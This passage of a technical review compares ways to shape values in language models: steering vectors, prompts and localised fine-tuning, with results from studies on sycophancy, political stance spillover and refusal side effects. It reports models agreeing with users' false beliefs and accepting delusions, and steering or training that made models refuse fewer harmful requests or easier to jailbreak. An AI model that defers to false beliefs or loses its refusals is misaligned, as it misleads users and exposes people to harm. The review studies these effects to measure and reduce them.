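Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found both patterns in one model, Gemma-2-9B. They used personas to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, probes could tell the three kinds of agreement apart perfectly, but the model produced them with largely the same heads. (The probes may partly detect the persona's wording, though they were still 97% accurate when only the situation created the pressure.)

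Agreement out of warmth was the only kind with attention heads that mattered more for it than for the other two kinds. There were 26 such heads among the 96 tested, but switching off the most important of them together removed less than 5% of the layer's effect. The persona was told to be accommodating and less careful as well as gentle, so the experiment can't show whether warmth alone leads to deference. Even so, a company that wants to keep the warmth and remove the deference will probably have more success using a separate direction than switching off a few heads.

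## Steering at run time compared with prompting

A company that wants an assistant that is warm but not deferential could steer it away from false agreement while it runs. It could also add "Be friendly, but say so when the user is wrong" to the system prompt. Steering is worth the extra effort only if it gives more control than prompting or has fewer side effects.

### The steering update and its strength

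Steering replaces the residual stream x at a chosen layer with

x′ = x + αv

where v is the value vector and α is the strength. If v has length 1, α is the length of the push. As in Liu's experiments with single neurons, only its length relative to x matters. If the push is g times as long as x and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the new vector and the old one is

similarity to the original = 1 / √(1 + g²)

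Adding a push 15% as long as x gives a result whose similarity to x is 0.99, so nearly everything the model had encoded remains. The similarity falls to 0.71 when the push is as long as x, and to 0.32 when it is three times as long.

A strong push also makes tokens harder to tell apart, because steering usually adds the same vector to all of them. If two tokens' vectors have the same length and are unrelated to each other and to v, their similarity after the push is g² / (1 + g²), which is 0.02 for the weakest of the three pushes and 0.9 for the strongest. With the strongest push, later layers receive almost the same input whatever the text contains, which is probably why oversteered models repeat themselves.

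Steering works only within a fairly narrow range of strengths. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) aimed for pushes about 15% as long as the residual stream, because a push of about 4% had no measurable effect. This required a strength of 20 in Llama-3.1-8B but 26 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, so a strength chosen for one model may not suit another. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards human values and tested whether it chose the answers that expressed them. Its accuracy peaked at strengths of 15 to 20 and fell at higher ones.

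### Broad comparisons with prompts

Studies of single behaviours give mixed results on whether steering works better than an instruction. The emotion circuit did slightly better than instructions in Llama, and ConVA did much better in Llama-2, but instructions separated ethical theories far more clearly than vectors did. These studies used different prompts, models and scores, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion.

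*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at a broad comparison. It covers 500 concepts and puts steering, prompting and fine-tuning through the same test. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the user's request (R) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

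The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a fluent reply that expresses the concept but ignores the request scores zero. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Some newer steering methods beat prompts on this score, but it does not measure whether steering has made the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore measured many more side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their eleven measures cover fluency, relevance, strict instruction-following, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks, refusals, truthfulness and two kinds of social bias. They scaled each loss by the measure's range and averaged all eleven.

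The main prompting method had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a short instruction for each concept. An instruction gives one combination of concept expression and side effects, while a steering method gives a curve of them because its strength can vary. No steering method was clearly better than prompting on either model, because none, at any strength, expressed the concept more strongly without greater side effects.

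The best-performing steering method, A-PSR, acts on all layers and learns how strongly to steer each token. On the 9B model, it raised the concept rating (out of 2) by 1.30 points, with average side effects of 0.12. It could make the model express a concept more strongly than the written instruction did, but only with more side effects.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts, with each steering method at the strength that gave its best overall score. The last column is the share of the overall improvement that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

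| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed instruction naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

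The last row is the most relevant to value vectors, since most researchers compute them as a difference in means. Here that method had a third of the written instruction's effect and damaged fluency far more. Yang and colleagues generally found worse trade-offs for vectors computed directly from activations than for trained interventions. They suggest this is partly because training, unlike subtracting averages, takes account of what an intervention does to the output.

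The test may be somewhat unfair to simple vectors. It applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which the developers of three trained methods had also used, while researchers who use a difference in means usually search for the best layer. The concepts came from a list of SAE features, and many have little to do with values, so a value vector might do better or worse than this average. But anyone who claims that a value vector beats a prompt should measure at least as many side effects as this test did.

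### Side effects on safety and politics

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) studied how changing one safety-related behaviour affects others. They worked with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered each model to refuse fewer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then tested it on 18 datasets, which also cover sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views. Two scores summarise the results:

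effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

spillover = √( average of (score after − score before)² over the datasets outside the target )

Raising a target score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so the effectiveness is 0.5. For spillover, suppose four other scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points. The average change is zero, but the spillover is 7.1 points because squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling.

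All five steering methods in the study substantially affected behaviours they were not meant to change. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and favouring particular brands, worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal reduced performance on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. These are the largest changes among many combinations of model, method and target, so a typical change would be smaller.

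Steering against hallucination had the least predictable effect on politics. Depending on the model, the effect ranged from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left. The newspaper might well steer its assistant against hallucination to stop it inventing quotations, and this could change the assistant's political slant. The editor could not predict the direction of the change from a test on another model. Since the spillover score ignores direction, the newspaper would need to check the political result separately.

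Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes had the side effect of improving scores unrelated to the target. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that they came from the particular direction used rather than from disturbing the model slightly.

### Correcting for spillover

If a company knew how each vector affects each value, it could choose strengths that cancel the side effects. Suppose that it has two vectors and measures what each does at a strength of 1:

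| | Effect on value one | Effect on value two |
|---|---|---|
| Vector one | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Vector two | +0.2 | +0.8 |

It wants to raise value one by 1 and leave value two unchanged, so the strengths s₁ and s₂ have to satisfy

1.0 s₁ + 0.2 s₂ = 1

0.4 s₁ + 0.8 s₂ = 0

The solution is s₁ = 1.11 and s₂ = −0.56. Vector one is slightly stronger than before, and subtracting some of vector two removes the unwanted rise in value two. Inverting the matrix of effects gives the solution for any request.

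Pan and colleagues tried a correction based on measured effects, but it failed. They used climate questions and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. When they gave the model small pushes along each vector, the effects were tiny, and those on other values were about as large as those on the target. The effects also varied across questions, with a standard deviation almost 12 times the mean.

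The correction formula amplified this noise and produced strengths in the millions. After the researchers scaled these down to a usable size, all four were positive and fairly similar, so the correction amounted to pushing every value up at once. On five test questions, it did no better than the simpler correction they finally chose. They explain that effects are proportional to strength only for pushes below about 1% of the residual stream's length, which are too small to steer the model usefully. Steering works at 15%, but a table of effects measured with small pushes doesn't predict the results at that strength.

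The simpler correction uses the overlaps between the vectors instead of their measured effects. For vectors of length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for social justice and future generations had an overlap of 0.87, so a push of 1 along the first is also a push of 0.87 along the second. If only these two vectors mattered, the strengths would have to satisfy

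s₁ + 0.87 s₂ = 1

0.87 s₁ + s₂ = 0

which gives 4.11 and −3.58. For two vectors, this leaves only the part of the first that is at right angles to the second, the same remainder that Han and colleagues computed for prompted and intrinsic vectors. With four values, inverting the 4 × 4 matrix of overlaps does the same for all of them together. It requires no further training or text generation.

The cancellation is exact at the layer where the push is added, but later layers are nonlinear, so the effect on the text has to be measured. Pan and colleagues had a judge model compare steered and unsteered answers to 200 questions and pick which emphasised each value more. A tie counted as half a win for the steered answer, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The net effect is the win rate for the target value minus the average win rate for the other three.

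| Vectors in Llama-3.2-3B | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 |
| Difference in means, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 |
| Principal component, uncorrected | 53.3% | 49.6% | +3.7 |
| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | +7.8 |
| Probe weights, uncorrected | 55.5% | 49.7% | +5.8 |

With the difference-in-means vectors, the correction more than doubled the net effect, but most of that gain came from a drop in the other values. These fell well below 50%, meaning that the steered answers emphasised them less than ordinary answers did, which would not suit a company that wanted them unchanged.

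The correction also weakened steering towards future generations. Steering increased emphasis on that value in 55.0% of judgements without the correction but in only 50.9% with it, counting ties as half, so the corrected vector had almost no effect. Since the vector for future generations overlapped so much with the one for social justice, the correction may have left little of it to steer with.

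The improvement was smaller in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, correcting the difference-in-means vectors raised their net effect from about 1 point to between 3 and 4. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correction added 4.7 points. The correction helped more when there were more values to separate. With eight values in Llama-3.2-3B, uncorrected steering had a net effect of −3.5, meaning that the other values rose more than the target. Correction raised the net effect to +9.0.

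Pan and colleagues also tried several alternatives:

- Projecting activations onto a subspace for each value failed in all 211 configurations. The best one slightly reduced emphasis on the target values, and stronger settings made the text repetitive or incoherent.
- Favouring tokens that a value-conditioned model finds more likely than a neutral one does reduced the output to repeated fragments.
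- Adding the vectors for different values at different layers had a net effect of only 1.5 points. In a separate test of all 24 ways to assign four values to four layers, no arrangement was clearly better than another.

Probe weights overlapped very little, so using them as vectors could avoid the problem. However, Pan and colleagues conclude that probes detect values but barely steer them. Their results in Llama-3.1-8B support this, but in Llama-3.2-3B the probe weights did as well as the uncorrected difference in means. The correction couldn't improve the probe weights because they had hardly any overlap to remove.

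A plain instruction to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points on the same 200 questions, compared with 14.0 for the best corrected vectors. The difference could be chance, but the instruction is much less work. Instructions can also be quite specific. In a smaller test with 20 questions, asking the model to adopt a persona raised the persona's own value by an average of 2.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered the others. The researchers built their vectors from the same kind of persona prompts, yet the vectors overlapped heavily. As with the ethical theories, reducing each instruction to an average activation seems to remove much of the difference between them.

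### Side effects that follow a theory of values

Some spillover between values is reasonable. On Schwartz's circle, security is close to conformity and far from stimulation. If steering vectors followed the same pattern, the pension provider could expect an assistant steered towards security to give somewhat more conformist advice too, and could decide in advance whether that was acceptable.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with a refined list of 20 values arranged in Schwartz's circle, where neighbours are 18 degrees apart. The theory then predicts how similar any two value vectors should be:

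predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the values)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each vector, then compared the actual similarities with these predictions.

They used seven steering methods. Four calculate the push from the difference between the model's activations for answers that express a value and for answers that do not. The other three search for a push that changes the output as intended, for example by making the value-aligned answer more probable. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation with the theory, and "gain" is how many percentage points more often the model chose the answer expressing the target value. Both models are base models.

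| Method | Basis | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | activations | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Difference in SAE features | activations | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | activations | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | activations | 0.27 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
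| Preference optimisation (BiPO) | output | 0.12 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Gradient descent (OPT) | output | 0.11 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| One simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | output | 0.03 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The methods based on activations match the theory moderately well, but the correlations for the methods based on outputs are too weak to distinguish from chance. Searching for any push that changes the answer can lead to one unrelated to how the model represents the value. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits worked at many unrelated heads.

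The same division appeared in the models' behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and tested the model on questions about the other 19. With activation-based methods, nearby values tended to gain more than distant ones. In Qwen, the rank correlation between closeness on the circle and the effect of steering was 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods and 0.08 to 0.20 for output-based methods. In Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for activation-based methods and negative for output-based ones.

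In Llama, most of the activation-based methods also steered the target itself much more effectively, which could explain part of the difference. ODESteer is a useful exception because its gain of 6.6 points was about the same as those of the output-based methods, but its side effects still followed the circle.

However, these side effects are predictable only after subtracting each vector's average effect on all the other values, as the researchers did before comparing values. If a security vector raised the other values by an average of 10 points and conformity by 12, only the extra 2 points would count. A general rise like this was the main problem in the climate experiments, where the vectors shared a large component that made answers more opinionated. A company would need to measure the general rise separately.

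The match with the theory was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the kind of model most customers use. For a difference in means, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The tests used questions with two possible answers, so they don't show whether a reader would notice the same pattern in free text.

Yang and colleagues generally found that trained interventions had smaller side effects for the same effect on the target, while Abootorabi and colleagues found that side effects were more predictable with vectors taken from activations. Both could be right, since the two studies cover different behaviours and mostly different methods. A company that can test its assistant thoroughly might prefer smaller side effects, while one that can test only a few values might prefer predictable ones, so that it knows which values to check.

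### Where steering may still help

The best-supported advantage of steering is that a company can adjust its strength by turning a vector up or down, without rewriting anything. Yang and colleagues also found that some steering methods could make a model express a concept more strongly than the instructions they tested. The effect of an instruction is harder to set precisely, and in the climate experiments it varied by a factor of two between natural phrasings of the same request. But prompts can also be graded to some extent, and *ValueFlow* (2026) is one attempt to do this, using calibrated levels of intensity.

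It is less clear that steering can mix values in exact proportions. Pan and colleagues argue that a mix such as 70% accuracy and 30% technology and economics is hard to put into words but easy to set as steering strengths. When they tested five unequal weightings on 100 questions each, the net effect was 1.9 points with the correction and −2.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They consider this measure too coarse for mixtures because it averages over several small changes.

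Steering might also resist contrary instructions from users, as ConVA did. To show an advantage over prompting, researchers would have to send the same contrary messages to a steered model and to one with a carefully written system prompt, with the steering and the prompt doing equal damage to other abilities.

A company can also combine the two. When Pan and colleagues used an instruction together with corrected steering at a readjusted strength, the net effect was 27.7 points, compared with 16.9 for the instruction alone. The quality of the answers was about the same as with corrected steering alone. So the company with the warm assistant could start with the sentence in its system prompt, measure how often the assistant still agrees with false beliefs, and add a vector only if the sentence isn't enough.

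## Training only the located components

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so unlike steering, it requires no intervention while the model runs. However, training on one value can also alter others. Localised fine-tuning tries to prevent this by training only selected components, or by freezing selected components and training the rest. Whether this is worth the extra work depends partly on how much ordinary fine-tuning changes unintentionally.

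### What else changes when a model learns one value

Arora and colleagues trained eight open models towards each of 15 values, using DPO with rank-4 LoRA adapters. The models had 8 to 13 billion parameters and ranged from base models to finished assistants. The researchers also tried a system prompt telling the model to express the value, both alone and combined with the training. The table shows the percentage of replies that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values, for four of the models.

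| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, assistant | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, assistant | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B, assistant | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

The prompt had a large effect on the assistants, but training alone hardly affected them. The base model responded to the prompt only after training.

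The amount of training data poorly predicted how often a value appeared in replies. When prompting and training were combined, justice appeared in 50% of replies after training on about 3,600 pairs, but curiosity appeared in only 14% after about 15,800.

Other values appeared along with the target. Models that learned justice often expressed fairness too, and those that learned creativity also expressed innovation. After training towards deception, the post-trained models most often expressed transparency and accountability, which are close to the opposite of deception. Arora and colleagues think that earlier safety training took precedence. But assistants may express these values by default, in which case the training towards deception only failed to remove them.

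Training on any of the 15 values made the models more validating, meaning more inclined to treat the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate. This happened even with values such as privacy and legality, which have no obvious connection to validation. Arora and colleagues treat the change as a sign of sycophancy, although their test didn't check whether the models accepted false beliefs.

The training also changed how many of 500 harmful instructions the models refused. Training towards empathy, honesty or legality increased refusals. Training towards creativity reduced them more than training towards violence or deception did. A company that wants a more creative assistant might not think to test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

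However, all these side effects were measured in models that had both the training and the prompt. Training alone barely moved the target value in the assistants, so the prompt may also be largely responsible for the side effects. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

### Political neurons

Spillover from training itself is clearer in politics. Suppose a free-market think tank trains an assistant on the think tank's own answers about the economy. It would not want this training to change the assistant's answers about race or gender. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that such shifts are common. They located neurons that might cause the shifts and froze those neurons to try to prevent them.

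Their training data has about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned twelve versions of each model they studied, one for each combination of topic and leaning.

They measured stance by asking the model 100 questions per topic and having GPT-4o-mini label each answer as left (−1) or right (+1). The model's score is the average of these labels. Llama-3.1-8B began at −0.78 on both race and the economy, meaning about 89% of its answers were labelled left, and at −0.21 on science. The prompt told the model to write from "a leaning perspective", and GPT-4o-mini had no label for neutral answers, so the scores measure which side a model takes when it has to take one.

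To find the neurons, the researchers gave the left-leaning and right-leaning versions for a topic the same text and compared every MLP neuron's activation at each token of the answer:

score = √( sum of (activation in right version − activation in left version)² / number of tokens )

If a neuron's activation differs by 1 on one token and by 3 on another, its score is √(10/2), or about 2.2. Both versions process the same text, so any difference must come from their weights.

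For each of six topics, the researchers kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron general if it was kept for all six topics, and topic-specific if it was kept for a given topic but not for all six. In the four models they studied, about 4.35% of neurons were general and 0.65% were topic-specific.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that political neurons make up roughly 5% of a model, but that figure follows from the threshold they chose. The more informative result is that 87% of the neurons listed for each topic were the same for all topics. Political stance may depend on a common set of neurons, or some neurons, most of them in the last layers, may change a lot in any fine-tuning. Comparing two versions of the model trained on a non-political contrast, such as formal and informal answers, would help distinguish these explanations.

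The patching experiment gives some support to the political explanation. Zhang and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning version and copied them into the original model as it generated text. Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics, while patching topic-specific neurons mainly affected the corresponding topic. However, they describe no random control. They also chose the neurons that differed most between the versions, so copying the activations was likely to carry over much of the difference anyway.

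### Freezing the general neurons

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues froze the output weights of the general neurons and trained the rest of each model on right-leaning answers about one topic. This reverses the usual form of localised fine-tuning, which trains only the located components.

They then measured spillover as the root mean square change in stance on the five other topics. A spillover of 0.5 is equivalent to 25 of every 100 answers switching sides. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a control that freezes random neurons.

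| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Zhang and colleagues report this as a reduction of 20.6%, but that figure is the absolute fall of about 0.21 on the stance scale. In relative terms, spillover fell by about a third. The other three models had relative reductions of 35% to 40%. (For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper reports 20.3%, but its own results show an absolute fall of only 0.15.)

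The benefit varied by topic, and training on science still caused almost as much spillover as before. The measurements are also noisy. Freezing random neurons should make little difference, yet it raised the spillover from training on race by 0.20, which is about the average reduction from freezing the general neurons. Still, freezing the general neurons left less spillover than both alternatives for every topic in all four models (24 cases), so chance can't explain the result.

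A method could also reduce spillover by weakening the training's overall effect. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's stance on the trained topic moved about as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that weaker training does not explain the reduced spillover.

The results depend heavily on how many neurons count as political. For Llama-3.1-8B, average spillover is 0.51 at a 2.5% threshold, 0.42 at 5% and 7.5%, and 0.58 at 25%, which is close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers chose 5% after trying eight thresholds on this same measure, so the main results are somewhat optimistic.

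They explain the rise at 25% by saying that a loose threshold no longer separates general neurons from topic-specific ones. But a looser threshold only adds neurons to the frozen set, which shouldn't bring spillover back if it passed through the general neurons alone. Perhaps training then relies more on the unfrozen neurons, and these also affect several topics.

The result is promising for the think tank, but incomplete. The tests of general quality cover only grammar and relevance, not knowledge or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare freezing with an obvious alternative that requires no knowledge of neurons, adding training examples on the other topics that preserve the model's original answers.

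### Training a small part of the model against sycophancy

The opposite approach is to freeze nearly everything and train only the located part. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used it to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B less sycophantic. They took questions from sources such as the Reddit forum AskHistorians and added a false belief to each. In one, the user claims that a panel of experts considers a group of German Expressionist painters to be Impressionists. Google's Gemini wrote one reply that went along with the claim and another that answered correctly.

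The researchers then chose what to train in four steps:

1. Run ready-made SAEs on nine layers of the smaller model and eleven of the larger one, and record each feature's average and highest activation over the text.
2. Train a probe on these activations to tell sycophantic replies from the others.
3. Use the SAE's own directions to convert the probe's weights from features back to entries of the MLP block's input.
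4. Keep the entries with the largest weights until they account for 20% of the total. This selected 3.2% of entries in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.

O'Brien and colleagues call the selected entries neurons. However, the converted vector has one number for each entry of the block's input, so the selected entries appear to be dimensions of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Each one combines contributions from thousands of neurons, which makes the method less precise than the paper's title suggests, though it could still work.

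During training, a mask zeroes the gradients of all MLP weights except those connected to the selected entries, so only those weights change. Each training example pairs a misleading question with a correct reply. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

The table shows part of the results. The first three columns give the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated view. Mirroring measures how far the model's position moves towards the user's, and delusion measures how readily it accepts delusional statements. Lower is better for both.

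| Model | Language research | Politics | Philosophy | Mirroring | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 91% | 50% | 90% | 4.39 | 2.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 50% | 80% | 50% | 2.68 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 99% | 74% | 99% | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 83% | 86% | 61% | 1.80 | 3.43 |

The method greatly reduced sycophancy on questions about philosophy and, in the smaller model, about language research. The paper's text also reports a reduction on politics, but in its results sycophancy on politics clearly increased in both models. Both models also became slightly more willing to accept delusions, which is worrying for a company that wants its assistant to correct false beliefs. Reducing one kind of deference evidently did not reduce every kind, although some kinds share attention heads.

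A score of 50% could also mean either that the user's opinion no longer affects the model's answers, or that the model always picks the same letter whatever the question. O'Brien and colleagues report no tests of general ability that could help rule out the second possibility.

They did not try training random entries either. In their closest comparison, they selected entries with a probe on raw activations instead of SAE features. That version did worse than the SAE version on most tests with the smaller model but better on several with the larger one, so the experiment doesn't show that the entries selected with the SAE are uniquely suitable for training.

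O'Brien and colleagues' claim that the method needs little data is also uncertain. They trained the probe on only about 1,200 prompts, but the dataset they generated has 20,000. Ordinary fine-tuning on another synthetic dataset reduced sycophancy less than their method did on philosophy, and in the larger model it had almost no effect on any of the three multiple-choice sets. Because the two methods used different data, this comparison can't separate the benefit of locating components from the benefit of better examples.

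### How much the choice of place adds

Two studies separate these effects better, although neither trains a model towards a tone or a political stance. The older one, *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), trains small additions to a few attention heads. It first learns a scaling vector for every head, with a penalty that keeps most scalings near zero, and selects the 3% of heads with the largest scalings. It then discards the scalings and trains a fixed vector for each selected head, which the model adds to that head's output.

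In Llama-2-7B, the method trains 32 vectors of 128 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers in total. Yin and colleagues report that it performed about as well as LoRA and similar methods across seven tasks while training 20 to 200 times fewer numbers.

They also trained vectors at heads chosen in other ways. The table shows average accuracy across three models and three tasks: picking true answers, working out family relationships and reasoning from an altered fact.

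| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 38.5% |
| Difference in means, at heads chosen by probes | 47.6% |
| Trained vectors, at random heads | 69.4% |
| Trained vectors, at heads chosen by probes | 71.9% |
| Trained vectors, at heads chosen by *LoFiT* | 73.4% |

Training vectors at random heads produced 31 of the 35 points gained, which fits the finding that optimised edits work at many unrelated heads. Choosing the heads well added another 4 points. The advantage was about 6 points on truthfulness, but on family relationships random heads did almost as well as the chosen ones.

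Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, made a more direct comparison by running the same training on mathematical reasoning with and without restricting it to located components. They first found the word at which a wrong solution departs from a right one. Then they learned a mask to select the attention heads and MLP neurons that, when doubled in strength, made the right continuation more likely. In both versions, they trained the model to prefer that continuation.

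| Model | Share of components in mask | Before | Trained with mask | Trained without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Training so few components achieved nearly the whole improvement, but training all the components worked just as well. In these runs, neither version lost more than 0.6 points on any of four tests of other abilities, so the mask that restricts training had little damage to prevent. It did help in one case where the researchers used a cruder way of finding the decisive word. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on general knowledge without the mask and 0.4 points with it.

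Choosing the right word mattered more than finding the right components. In the masked version of Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 52.5% with the better way of choosing the word and 44.0% with the cruder one. So if training is short and its examples are precise, restricting it to located components may add very little. Political fine-tuning is different because its examples seem to shift the model on several topics, and freezing the other components could limit that spread.

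### Counting the cost

Researchers often present a small number of trained parameters as an advantage, but fewer parameters don't always mean less work. *ReFT* (2024), which stands for representation fine-tuning, is a useful example because it trains very few numbers without locating anything. It learns a change to the residual stream at layers and token positions that the researchers choose by trial:

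x′ = x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

The rows of R are r directions. The formula replaces Rx, the residual stream's current position along those directions, with a learned position, Wx + b, and leaves the rest of x unchanged. In the original paper's tests, the method needed 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA.

Most of this saving comes from intervening in fewer places. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a steering vector has n + 1 trained parameters and representation fine-tuning has 2rn + 1, where n is the length of the residual stream and r is the rank. With n = 4,096 and r = 4, these are 4,097 and 32,769 parameters. A rank-4 LoRA adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 32,768, but LoRA usually changes several matrices in every layer. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 2.1 million parameters.

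The next table compares the methods on everything a customer would have to provide.

| Method | What training changes | Examples | Extra work to locate | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | nothing | none | none | more text to process with each request |
| LoRA, rank 4 | about 2.1 million numbers, as above | 637 to 66,509 pairs per value for Arora and colleagues | none | none once merged into the weights |
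| *ReFT*, rank 4 | 32,769 numbers per layer | up to about 170,000 | trials of layers and positions | small and fixed |
| *LoFiT*, on Llama-2-7B | 4,096 numbers | up to 500 | one training run to choose heads | one added vector per edited layer |
| Freezing general political neurons (Zhang and colleagues) | everything except about 4% of neurons | about 1,000 questions per topic | twelve fine-tuned models | none |
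| Training against sycophancy (O'Brien and colleagues) | about 3% of MLP weights in selected layers | a set of 20,000 prompts | SAEs for the selected layers and a probe | none |
| Training a located circuit (Prakash and colleagues) | 0.13% to 1.59% of heads and neurons | 510 to 1,283 | paired right and wrong solutions, and a learned mask | none |

Training 1% of the components takes more than 1% of the computation needed to train all of them, because the model still has to process every example and the computer has to work backwards through the layers to find the gradients. Zhang et al. and O'Brien et al. both set unwanted gradients to zero at that stage, so they save little of this work.

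Training fewer numbers saves storage. At two bytes per number, 4,096 numbers take up about 8 kilobytes and 2.1 million take up about 4 megabytes. The difference is negligible for a company with one customised version of a model, but a provider that keeps 10,000 versions would need about 80 megabytes instead of 42 gigabytes, which could matter if they all had to be in memory at once.

Ordinary fine-tuning also takes computing time. Arora and colleagues needed about three days on eight Nvidia H100 processors to train one model for each of the 15 values, or roughly 38 processor-hours per model. For the finished assistants, a prompt had a much larger effect and took almost no computing time.

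### When locating pays for itself

If locating the components costs L, each customisation costs C to train, and N customers use the same map of components, then

cost per customisation = C + L / N

Zhang and colleagues trained twelve models to find the general political neurons. If each later customisation takes one similar training run, serving a single customer takes 13 runs in total instead of one. The average falls to two runs per customer with 12 customers, and to 1.12 with 100, which is 12% more than ordinary fine-tuning.

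The extra work is justified only if it achieves something that ordinary fine-tuning does not. The think tank might find it worthwhile for keeping five other political stances closer to where they were, especially if a provider had already made the map. The case is weaker for the company that wants a less sycophantic assistant, since the same training made some kinds of deference worse. A company whose model has no public SAEs would also have to train them or locate the components in another way.

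The calculation is valid only if one map works for every customer. Zhang and colleagues tested the frozen neurons only on the six topics they had used to find them, and only with training towards the right. A provider could check whether the map works more widely with fairly little work, by locating the neurons with five topics, training on the sixth with those neurons frozen, and measuring whether spillover still falls by a third. Even if it does, making the map may take more work than it saves if customers use the model for only a few months.

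## Predicting and shaping what training teaches

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models before they knew which political neurons to freeze. A company would save much more if it could predict from the training data what a model would learn, because it could then correct the data or change the training method before paying for a run.

### Measuring training data along a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed making such a forecast with persona vectors, their value vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that creating a persona vector requires only a trait's name and a one-line description, from which a strong language model writes the contrasting system prompts.

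To screen a training set, the company compares every training reply with the reply that the model would have given without the training:

expected shift = average of (projection of the training reply − projection of the model's own reply)

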